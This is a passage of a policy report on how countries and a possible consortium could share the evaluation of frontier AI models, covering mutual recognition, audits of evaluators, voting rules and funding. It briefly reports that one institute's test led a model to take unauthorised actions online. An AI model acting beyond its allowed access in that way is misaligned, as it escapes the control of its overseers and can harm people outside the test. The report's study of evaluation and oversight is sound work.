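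China has no close equivalent. Araujo and colleagues found that a Chinese AI safety network launched in 2024 had little government involvement. In 2025 several leading Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad. Legal power rests mainly with the internet regulator, which requires security assessments for many AI services offered to the public. A consortium that wanted Chinese test results might therefore need separate Chinese partners for the science and for access.

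### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

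Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can commission outsiders to do the work, and their access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A consortium with no legal powers of its own could therefore see its work enforced if the AI Office commissioned one of its accredited evaluators and acted on the result under EU law. But formal evaluations are unlikely to be common soon, because the European Commission says its first choice for checking compliance is technical discussions with developers.

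The United States has no comparable law. President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June 2026, and the White House completed the resulting framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework covers only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order sets no public criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most capable models. A foreign institute therefore cannot tell whether it could qualify.

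However, the US government can stop a model without a testing law. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. A consortium that warned only the American evaluator might not reach the people who could act.

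Members of Congress have proposed strengthening the centre. A July bill would have written its existing role into law and raised its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and had the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

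### The Network

The ten founding members of the Network (NAAIMES) first met in San Francisco in November 2024, at the invitation of the United States. They include Kenya, which has no frontier developer, but not China.

The Network's leading members dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's institute replaced it with "security" in February, and the American institute became CAISI in June. The Network also dropped the word at its San Diego meeting in December. The UK government attributed that change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is also more accurate, because members compare methods of measurement and do not certify models as safe.

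As coordinator, Britain helps to shape the Network's work but cannot give other members orders. Members can agree on guidance, run joint tests and publish what they learn. The Network cannot require a member to test a model, reveal a result or adopt a method, and it cannot require a developer to give it access.

Governments also take part for their own reasons, which the United States has stated unusually openly. In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI's participation aimed to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests. The centre's official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

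These aims are compatible with good measurement. American developers would save money if one respected test satisfied every country where they sell, so the United States has a reason to make common methods credible. But the aims conflict with good measurement when a test reveals a danger in an American model and a foreign government might respond by restricting sales. In that case, the other members should have the evidence itself, not only the American centre's summary.

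### Four ways to divide the work

The loosest arrangement is *information exchange*. Institutes send one another methods, reports, test logs and warnings, and each makes its own decisions. Britain and the United States have such an agreement, and the Network provides a forum for ten members. If results conflict, the teams can compare logs, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in their pilot, but no team has to change its conclusion. Exchange is easy to start because no government gives up control. It works badly if one side mostly receives. An institute that has stopped publishing can still share results privately, but its partners cannot easily tell how much it is withholding.

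*Specialisation by risk* saves more work. If five institutes each test a model for four risks, they run 20 evaluations. If one institute leads on each risk and another checks its work, they run eight. The lead institute sends the others its findings, with enough evidence for the second institute to repeat the most important parts of the evaluation. If the two disagree, a third can test the disputed point.

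If only one institute evaluated a risk, there would be no conflicting results to reveal its mistakes, and the other members would gradually lose the skill to judge its work. If its government told it to stop sharing, as the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing, every other member would lose its main source of evidence on that risk. For each risk, members should therefore choose a specialist and a second institute that do not depend on the same government or the same developers' goodwill.

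Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. The testing institute sends a signed report and supporting records, and the agreement sets out when the receiving country may challenge the result. This saves the most work for countries that want their own rules but cannot test every model.

In a *central laboratory*, members would pool money and specialists, developers would give one institution access to their models, and every member would receive its reports. The laboratory would produce one result for all members, so they would need a right to appeal it and a second team, inside or outside the laboratory, to hear the appeal. A national institute could still publish a conflicting result. Small states would gain the most. The United States would have the most to lose because it would give international staff access to models that its government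 treats as a matter of national security.

Britain has moved a little in this direction. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of the UK institute (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An institute that tests for many countries would do some of a central laboratory's work, but it would still answer to the British government. It might also depend on the US government. The Cabinet Office said the institute began evaluating the latest models after work with developers "and the US Government", which suggests that Washington may have had some influence over its access.

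These arrangements can coexist. Members could exchange information about every risk, divide the routine testing, and recognise one another's results only for tests with settled methods. A central laboratory makes more sense later, if at all, because it needs the most trust and money.

### Mutual recognition, worked through

A country can accept another country's measurement, such as the finding that a model solved 40% of certain hacking tasks, without accepting its decision that the model is safe enough to sell. Countries already do this with chemicals. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, member countries must accept safety data from another member's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and quality rules, but each country still decides whether to allow the chemical.

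Suppose Britain and Japan make a similar agreement for AI. The British institute tests Heron, the imagined model from earlier examples, and the developer then wants to sell it in Japan. The agreement covers one hacking test, and both countries require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of the test's tasks.

The British institute sends its report, logs, prompts and settings, along with a code that identifies the exact version of Heron, but not the weights. Japanese staff check that the developer plans to sell the same version and that the British team followed the agreed method.

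They then need to consider how much results vary between institutes. In the earlier comparison of five institutes, the averages had a standard deviation of four points, so about 95% of results should fall within eight points of the average that many institutes would get. Japan could therefore accept a British score of 42% or lower as evidence that Heron is below the threshold. A score of 46% would be too close to the threshold, so Japan could ask for a second test. Both countries would require the safeguards anyway if the score were above 50%.

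Even with the British result, the Japanese institute would test safeguards in Japanese itself, because they can be much weaker than in English, as the Network found in its second joint exercise. Japan could also set a stricter threshold, say 35%, and still use the British measurement.

The saving could be large. Testing Heron took 48 team-weeks in the earlier example, so ten countries that each repeated all the tests would need 480 team-weeks. If one country ran the full set and the other nine each spent four team-weeks on local checks, the total would be 84.

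If Japan relied on British tests to make this saving, it would also inherit any mistakes in them. In the earlier example, a second independent test cut the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to 1%. If Japan repeated only a random quarter of the British tests, it would still miss about 7.8%. Random repeats are worth doing because they can reveal that an institute has become careless, but they give little protection against any particular dangerous model.

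Japan therefore needs a right to reopen the question. The agreement could allow this when:

- the developer has changed the model, its tools or its safeguards since the test;
- an accident or another evaluator's finding casts doubt on the result;
- the score is too close to the threshold;
- conditions in Japan differ in a way that affects the risk, such as the language or the software that hospitals use;
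- the British institute refuses to share its records or has lost its independence.

If these grounds were too broad, Japan could use them to protect its own AI companies from foreign competition. Japan should therefore have to give written reasons and share its evidence, and a retest should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days. Sales could continue in the meantime unless Japan had evidence of an urgent danger. If the two institutes still disagreed after the retest, a third could run both versions of the test on the same tasks to find the cause. Japan would keep the final say over its own market, but would have to explain its decision publicly.

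American participation would be harder to arrange. Public accounts of the voluntary framework and the two bills describe no way for a foreign test to replace an American one. Under the Great American AI Act, a foreign evaluator would presumably need an American licence before its audit could count. The centre has a mandate to resist foreign regulation, so the United States might welcome an agreement under which other countries accepted American results, but it would have less reason to accept theirs. Other countries could hardly rely on American results while the centre kept its assessments secret. Recognition could start with publicly available models, which every institute can test without the US government's help. The American centre already tests Chinese models this way, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

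### Checking the checkers

Mutual recognition depends on confidence in the other country's evaluator. In aviation, international audits provide this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards, but national authorities license pilots and inspect airlines. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well those authorities do their job.

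Its auditors look at eight parts of a country's oversight system:

1. basic aviation law;
2. detailed regulations;
3. an authority with enough power and money;
4. qualified inspectors;
5. technical guidance for them;
6. licensing and certification;
7. continuing surveillance;
8. a way to get safety problems fixed.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the country's score is the share with satisfactory answers. The country then writes a plan to correct its weaknesses. If ICAO finds an immediate risk that a country is failing to deal with, it warns the other members and eventually the public.

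ICAO's audits support a form of mutual recognition. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, members must accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum standards. The audits help members judge which countries meet those standards. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can act on its findings. When ICAO found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand reformed its system, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

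A consortium could audit national AI evaluators in much the same way. Auditors could ask who can stop the evaluator from publishing, who can dismiss its director, whether its staff can test for each risk they cover, and how it keeps dangerous models isolated. In late 2026 both leading institutes would have had something to correct. The American centre had no permanent director and was not publishing its assessments, while the British institute was strengthening the security of its test environments after one of its tests led to unauthorised actions online. An audit of evaluators would be much narrower than Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries, described earlier, which draws partly on ICAO's example, and it would not require countries to agree on how to regulate AI.

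A single score could hide an important weakness. Suppose an evaluator gave satisfactory answers to 90 of 100 questions, and the other ten all concerned political interference. Its score of 90% would look good even though nobody could trust its most sensitive findings. The consortium should therefore publish a separate result for each subject and recognize only evaluators that meet certain requirements, such as access to complete test records.

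Aviation authorities also have legal powers and decades of accident data, while most AI evaluators have neither. Yet even aviation oversight that looks strong on paper can fail in practice, as American supervision of the Boeing 737 MAX did. An audit of an AI evaluator should therefore include a practical test of whether it can find dangers, for example by using the planted flaws described earlier. Like ICAO's audits, it would need the country's consent. A consortium could not force a secret national laboratory to accept an audit, but its members could refuse to recognise that laboratory's results.

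## Legal form, membership and voting

An organisation that assigns testers, audits national evaluators and publishes warnings needs a legal form, a list of members and a way to settle disagreements. These choices largely determine who can stop it from publishing an unwelcome result.

### Four possible forms

The body could be a scientific panel, a public-private consortium, an industry self-regulator or a treaty agency.

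| Form | Mandate | Speed | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Summarises research | Months to years per report | None beyond its reputation | High if scientists control the text |
| Public-private consortium | Tests models, writes standards, accredits evaluators | Can start within months | Contracts with members, plus any weight that regulators give its results | Depends on who votes |
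| Industry self-regulator | Sets and polices rules for member companies | Can start within months | Can expel members, but needs a government behind it to do much more | Low unless outsiders control the board |
| Treaty agency | Checks that states keep their commitments | Takes years to create | International law, as far as states accept it | Protected from companies, exposed to governments |

A consortium or self-regulator can begin as a non-profit association under one country's law. Its founding contract gives it no power over anyone who has not signed. A treaty agency can hold states to their promises, but only after enough of them have ratified the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, long enough for a developer that releases a model every ten weeks to release about 22.

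Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the consortium's legal form open. Governments could create it by treaty, or it could grow out of a market of private evaluators. One of their precedents for a private body is the Geosynthetic Institute, which deals with fabrics that stabilise and drain soil. Its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, universities and US government agencies, and its five branches accredit laboratories, certify products and write specifications, among other things. Companies and their testers can therefore share one organisation. However, methods for evaluating frontier AI are less settled than those laboratories use to measure the strength of a fabric.

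### The 2023 proposals and what followed

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four models for international bodies:

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would seek scientific agreement about benefits and risks. It would have little research to draw on, and governments might politicise it.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its standards might come too late, and important states might not join.
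- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it, but might spread dangerous technology in the process.
- An *AI Safety Project* would give leading researchers computing power and access to models. Developers might refuse the access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do more good.

An evaluation consortium would do much of the Governance Organization's work. A 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorts proposals into seven models: scientific agreement, political agreement, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that their consortium would contribute to the first six. These jobs can conflict, because developers and states may speak less freely in a scientific discussion if the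 same body can later penalise them.

Since 2023, governments have mostly created bodies that require them to give up little. Two scientific panels now exist. The Network of national evaluators writes guidance, as the proposed Governance Organization would, but does not monitor compliance. The World AI Cooperation Organisation has a much broader purpose than inspection. No known international body supplies frontier models to countries that lack them or runs a shared safety laboratory on the scale that Ho and colleagues imagined.

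### Scientific panels

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the writers at first worked with governments. The writers summarised research on what advanced AI could do, its risks, and how well anyone could test or reduce them. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, but the chair had the final say over the text.

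This arrangement produced an interim report in about six months. Ireland's representative objected in writing that the report's tone was too negative, but could not delay its publication. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The interim report was limited to published sources, without access to classified or proprietary data, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich.

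At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), representatives of 195 governments approve each line of the summary for policymakers, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. An assessment usually takes five to seven years. An AI assessment on that schedule, begun when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, would appear between 2028 and 2030.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to nearly every government, so they recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's benefits and risks, with several years between editions and deep involvement from member states. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, hosted permanently by a body such as the Network, the OECD or the International Science Council. Some coordination would let the UN use the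 scientists' technical work, but too much could slow the annual report.

The UN chose a different design in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and states discuss AI in a separate forum. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a similar scientist-led UN process, fearing that it would dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments. The panel can work quickly, and had issued two thematic briefs by late November 2026, but governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

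Neither panel tests models, so both would benefit from a consortium's measurements. They could also help check the consortium, since their experts would have to decide how much weight to give its results.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulator, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be modeled on FINRA, which can inspect, fine or expel US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

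*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. Within days, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026).

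Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

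OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. No announcement of a launch was known as of early December.

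李 lists four planned tasks for the authority: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, deciding how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accrediting auditors. Accrediting auditors is urgent because leading developers have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, possibly before the authority exists. The authority's planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. According to Stan, no one had explained publicly how it would enforce its rules.

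Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, but the rules could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The authority would define "capable enough", so three companies could decide when their rivals have to comply. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing association, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public concern.

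Independence is another weakness. One reported candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and another, Beth Barnes, runs METR, which evaluates the founding companies' models. It was unclear whether the planners had approached either. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes concerns about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. The article also predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American industry. It proposes separating the work of defining safety, building test tools and running the tests, so that companies could help with the tools without influencing the definition.

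The comparison with FINRA also fails on enforcement. A US brokerage firm generally cannot deal with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. An AI company that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. Unless governments or large customers require membership, the authority's rules will bind only companies that want to follow them.

### Why nuclear inspection is hard to copy

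The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect nuclear sites because states have agreed to let it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Each signs an agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. Many have also signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. The agency cannot punish a state, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

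Inspectors can check a declaration partly by measuring material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 511 kg, 9 kg is missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Unless measurement error explains the gap, someone may have diverted the material.

This method does not work for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inspector who counted one copy before the theft would still count one afterwards. Copying is also fast, since a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second.

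Computer chips are easier to count, and Ho and colleagues discuss whether an agency could detect and inspect large data centres. Doing so might reveal a large training run, but not what the resulting model could do. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in four years, and inspectors might not notice a project that small.

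Another difficulty is that an AI agency would need to start by inspecting the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five weapon states it recognises accept them voluntarily. The United States and China would both worry that inspectors might learn state secrets. Governments overcame such worries to agree on chemical weapons inspections, but they have never agreed on a verification system for biological weapons.

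A treaty agency could eventually check declared data centres, but testing what a model can do requires different skills, and the methods must change much faster. A consortium could start testing models without waiting for a treaty.

### Who should have full membership

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest two classes of member. Active members, who have no conflict of interest, would make decisions and write standards. Members with a real or apparent conflict, such as developers, would have passive rights. The proposal does not define these rights, but they could include attending meetings, seeing drafts and correcting factual errors.

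Deciding who has a conflict of interest is difficult. The communication hub in the earlier example had eight developers, ten evaluators and twelve governments. If six of the evaluators earn money from developers, and most of the developers are based in two of the twelve countries, a strict rule would leave only ten governments and four evaluators as active members. Few of these fourteen might have worked with frontier models.

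A practical compromise is to deny developers a vote on findings and safety thresholds, and to let the other members vote except where they have a direct interest. An evaluator could then vote on every report except those about its own clients. Making a government abstain on reports about its own companies would be harder, because a country with leading developers might refuse to join on those terms.

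Developers need a reason to join. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that patent consortia have failed when companies had too little incentive to take part. A consortium could offer developers early warning of dangers found in rival models, and test results that several countries accept. It could also let them vote on how evaluators protect developers' secrets, an issue that affects them directly but has little effect on the findings.

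Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries with frontier developers or relevant expertise could deal with urgent risks first. But this group might find it harder to recruit other countries later, since those countries would have had no part in writing the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want experts and governments from the Global South involved in running the consortium. The founders could reserve seats for them and promise to review the rules once those seats are filled.

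### Voting on a report that a company opposes

Suppose the 30 organisations must decide whether to publish a report finding that Heron, the imagined model from earlier examples, can disable common security software. Heron's developer, the leading AI company in one member country, objects. That country's government and four allies vote against publication, and the other seven governments vote for it. The evaluators support publication by eight votes to two. The developers oppose it by six to two, since the next report could be about any of them.

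Under weighted voting, the members in this example hold 100 votes in total. Governments have 60: 25 for the home government, 12 for its four allies and 23 for the other seven. Evaluators as a group have 20 votes and developers have another 20, shared equally within each group. With split chambers, the three groups vote separately, and a decision needs a majority in each.

| Voting rule | All 30 members vote | Developers do not vote |
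|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Blocked, 13 against | Blocked, 7 against |
| Simple majority | Published, 17–13 | Published, 15–7 |
| Two-thirds majority | Blocked, 57% in favour | Published, 68% in favour |
| Weighted majority | Blocked, 44–56 | Blocked, 39–41 |
| Split chambers | Blocked, developers vote 2–6 | Published, 7–5 and 8–2 |

A consensus rule lets any member block a decision. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would use it for the consortium's first standards, which makes sense because members are more likely to apply rules they have accepted. But it is a poor way to decide whether to publish an inconvenient finding.

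Weighted voting may persuade powerful countries to stay, but here it nearly gives the home government a veto. Separate chambers for governments and evaluators prevent either group from outvoting the other, but they can make a few votes decisive. If developers do not vote, the home government needs to change only one other government's vote to produce a 6–6 tie and block the report. Under a simple majority of the same 22 members, it would have to change four votes.

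The members could also agree to publish each report unless enough of them vote to stop it. The World Trade Organization uses a strong version of this rule. Its members adopt a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, and the winning side has no reason to agree. But since 2019 a losing country has been able to delay adoption by appealing to a body that has too few judges to hear the case. A consortium that copied the rule would have to prevent appeals from delaying publication indefinitely.

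Better still, the members would not vote on scientific findings. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, funders set budgets and general research aims, while researchers control much of the daily work. A consortium's members could similarly vote on budgets, standards and new members, and leave findings to a scientific board that they could not dismiss over a particular report. Heron's developer would have perhaps two weeks to correct errors and point out details that could help attackers. The consortium would then publish the report with the developer's objections attached. Some governments may refuse to give up the power to stop a report that embarrasses them.

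### How such organisations fail

Of the 561 intergovernmental organisations that states created between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) have ceased to exist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* for two main causes: wars, economic crises and shifts of power can make cooperation too burdensome, and some organisations never grow beyond a few members or develop strong central leadership.

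International organisations are more likely to stagnate than to close. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations since 1950 and found that about 52% were functioning and 10% were essentially dead. The other 38% were "zombies" that made no progress on their mandates. Organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and act autonomously. An AI consortium would differ from a trade bloc in many ways, but it might depend even more on talented staff, because AI developers compete for the same specialists.

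Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several other ways in which a consortium could fail. Each has a plausible remedy, but the remedies have costs.

| Failure | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or evaluators use it to lobby governments | Limit their votes and choose a board from several professions | The board knows less about the newest models |
| Nobody enforces its standards | Persuade several regulators to commit in advance to using them | A slower start, and more influence for those regulators |
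| Other regions see it as a Western body | Give full seats and staff posts to countries without frontier developers | Slower agreement |
| Its methods fall behind the technology | Let each standard expire after a year | Staff spend much of their time on renewals |
| Members collect information but contribute little | Share restricted reports only with members that supply tests, data or staff | Poorer countries need exemptions |
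| A dominant member leaves | Limit how much of the testing any one member does | Less use of the strongest member's skills |
| Good staff leave and governments take control | Let the director hire freely, and close the body after five years unless members renew it | A political dispute could end a useful organisation |

An international organisation can survive the departure of a large member. Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reform. For an AI consortium, the effect would depend largely on access to models. If the United States left and American developers stopped cooperating, the remaining members could reform their rules but would have few unreleased frontier models to test.

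No rule can prevent a war or financial crisis, but Debre and Dijkstra (2020) found that organisations with larger permanent staffs cope better with outside pressure. A large staff may also make stagnation harder to avoid, since it can keep an organisation running after it has stopped making progress.

Members therefore need a way to notice stagnation early. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record. A consortium should also compare its output with the growth of the industry. If it tested 12 of 26 new frontier models in one year and 15 of 60 five years later, the number it tested would have risen by a quarter, but the share would have fallen from 46% to 25%.

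## Who pays

Voting rules cannot protect a consortium from a member that pays for most of its work and threatens to stop. How much the threat matters depends on the size of the budget and how many others could replace the money.

### What it would cost

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the question of funding open, so any estimate has to draw on other sources. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give the UK AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The government has since promised an extra £120 million (about $161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread the extra money evenly over four years, the institute would have about £90 million ($120 million) a year.

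A second estimate is based on the amount of testing required. In the earlier example, five developers released 26 models a year. The table shows what it might cost to test them all, assuming that a team has five people, works 48 weeks a year and costs $400,000 per person, including equipment and secure offices.

| Work | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models | Eight teams for six weeks per model | $52 million |
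| Red teaming during training | Two teams for 12 weeks per model | $26 million |
| Repeating a fifth of the tests on finished models | Five extra teams | $10 million |
| Running AI agents | 10,000 runs per model at $100 each | $26 million |
| Measuring how long tasks take skilled people | Four new task sets at $1.5 million each | $6 million |
| Standards, accreditation, security and administration | 60 staff at $300,000 each | $18 million |
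| **Total** | | **$138 million** |

The cost of agent runs is especially uncertain. A run costs $100 if the agent processes 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) at an average price of $5 per million. Runs five times as long would cost $500 each and raise the total to $242 million. Evaluators could limit the cost by using long runs only for tasks that need them. With 9,000 runs at $20 and 1,000 at $500 per model, the runs for all 26 models would cost about $18 million.

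The British budget provides a rough check. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million ($88 million) in 2025/26, so it spent at most about $880,000 per technical employee, including computing and overheads. At that rate, the 220 testers in the table would cost up to $194 million. A budget of $140 million to $190 million therefore seems plausible. Members would need less new money if their national evaluators did some of the tests.

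Salaries could change the total even more. If matching AI developers' pay raised the cost of each tester to $1 million, the budget would grow by $132 million and almost double. But lower pay could drive testers away. If half of them left each year and each replacement took six months to become useful, the consortium would lose a quarter of its testing time.

Staff borrowed from developers would cost less, but they would be testing models built by their colleagues or their employer's rivals. The consortium could instead hire its own testers on fixed three-year terms and, like many international organisations, offer salaries free of national income tax. It would also need a waiting period before testers could join a developer whose models they had tested, since a tester who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. The waiting period would make recruitment harder, so the consortium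 might have to pay testers during it.

### Contributions from states

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's contribution on its average net national income over the latest three years with available figures, but gives every member one vote. For 2026, CERN set total contributions at 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany's share is 20.4%, Britain's 15.1%, France's 13.0% and Estonia's 0.17%. Germany, Britain and France together provide almost half the money but have three of the 25 votes.

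Suppose five countries fund a consortium with a budget of $150 million under the same rule. Their national incomes total $10 trillion, so each pays $15 million per trillion dollars of income. If the largest member leaves, the other four have a combined income of $6 trillion and must pay $25 million per trillion to keep the same budget.

| Member | National income | Contribution | Contribution if A leaves |
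|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 trillion | $60 million | – |
| B | $3 trillion | $45 million | $75 million |
| C | $2 trillion | $30 million | $50 million |
| D | $0.6 trillion | $9 million | $15 million |
| E | $0.4 trillion | $6 million | $10 million |

Each remaining member pays two thirds more. If Germany left CERN, by contrast, the others would pay about 26% more, because CERN has more members and depends less on any one of them.

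Under a simple majority, C, D and E could outvote A and B while paying 30% of the budget. CERN's budget needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which would mean four votes out of five here. Any two members could then block the budget, whether they pay 70% of it, like A and B, or 10%, like D and E.

A contributor's leverage comes from its ability to leave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that CERN's larger contributors have occasionally sought influence in proportion to their payments, and have mostly failed. Contributors to an evaluation consortium might have more reason to seek influence, because its findings could embarrass their leading companies, which particle physics experiments rarely do. Their threats to leave would also be more believable than at CERN, because they could still read the consortium's public reports after leaving.

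CERN's convention offers some protection. Its council can set a minimum period for which members must take part in a programme and cap any member's share of the cost. If the consortium capped each share at 30%, A and B would pay $45 million each, C $40 million, D $12 million and E $8 million. If A left, the others would have to raise their combined payments by 43% instead of 67%. But the two poorest members would pay a third more from the start.

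CERN also takes away a member's vote once its unpaid contributions exceed the contributions due for the current year and the year before combined. Under that rule, A could owe $120 million and still vote. A consortium with no accelerator to sell or borrow against would need a stricter limit. A reserve of $60 million would give it a year to replace A's contribution.

National politics can interrupt payments even if no government intends to use funding as leverage. DSIT describes its figures up to 2029/30 as a guide rather than a guarantee. In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to authorise funding for the national testing centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending laws.

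### Fees from developers

Developers could pay instead, since they create the risk and can afford the tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention one version in which developers pay evaluators, who pass on part of the money to the consortium as dues or licence fees. If developers also choose their evaluators, they can influence the results by picking a lenient one. The consortium would have a conflict of interest too, because it would lose income from dues if it withdrew an evaluator's certificate.

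The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court began to require heavily polluting plants there to hire private auditors, who measured pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing how plants got their auditors, and who paid them, would make the reports more accurate.

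The two-year experiment, which began in 2009, covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, often too little to cover proper measurements.
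- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

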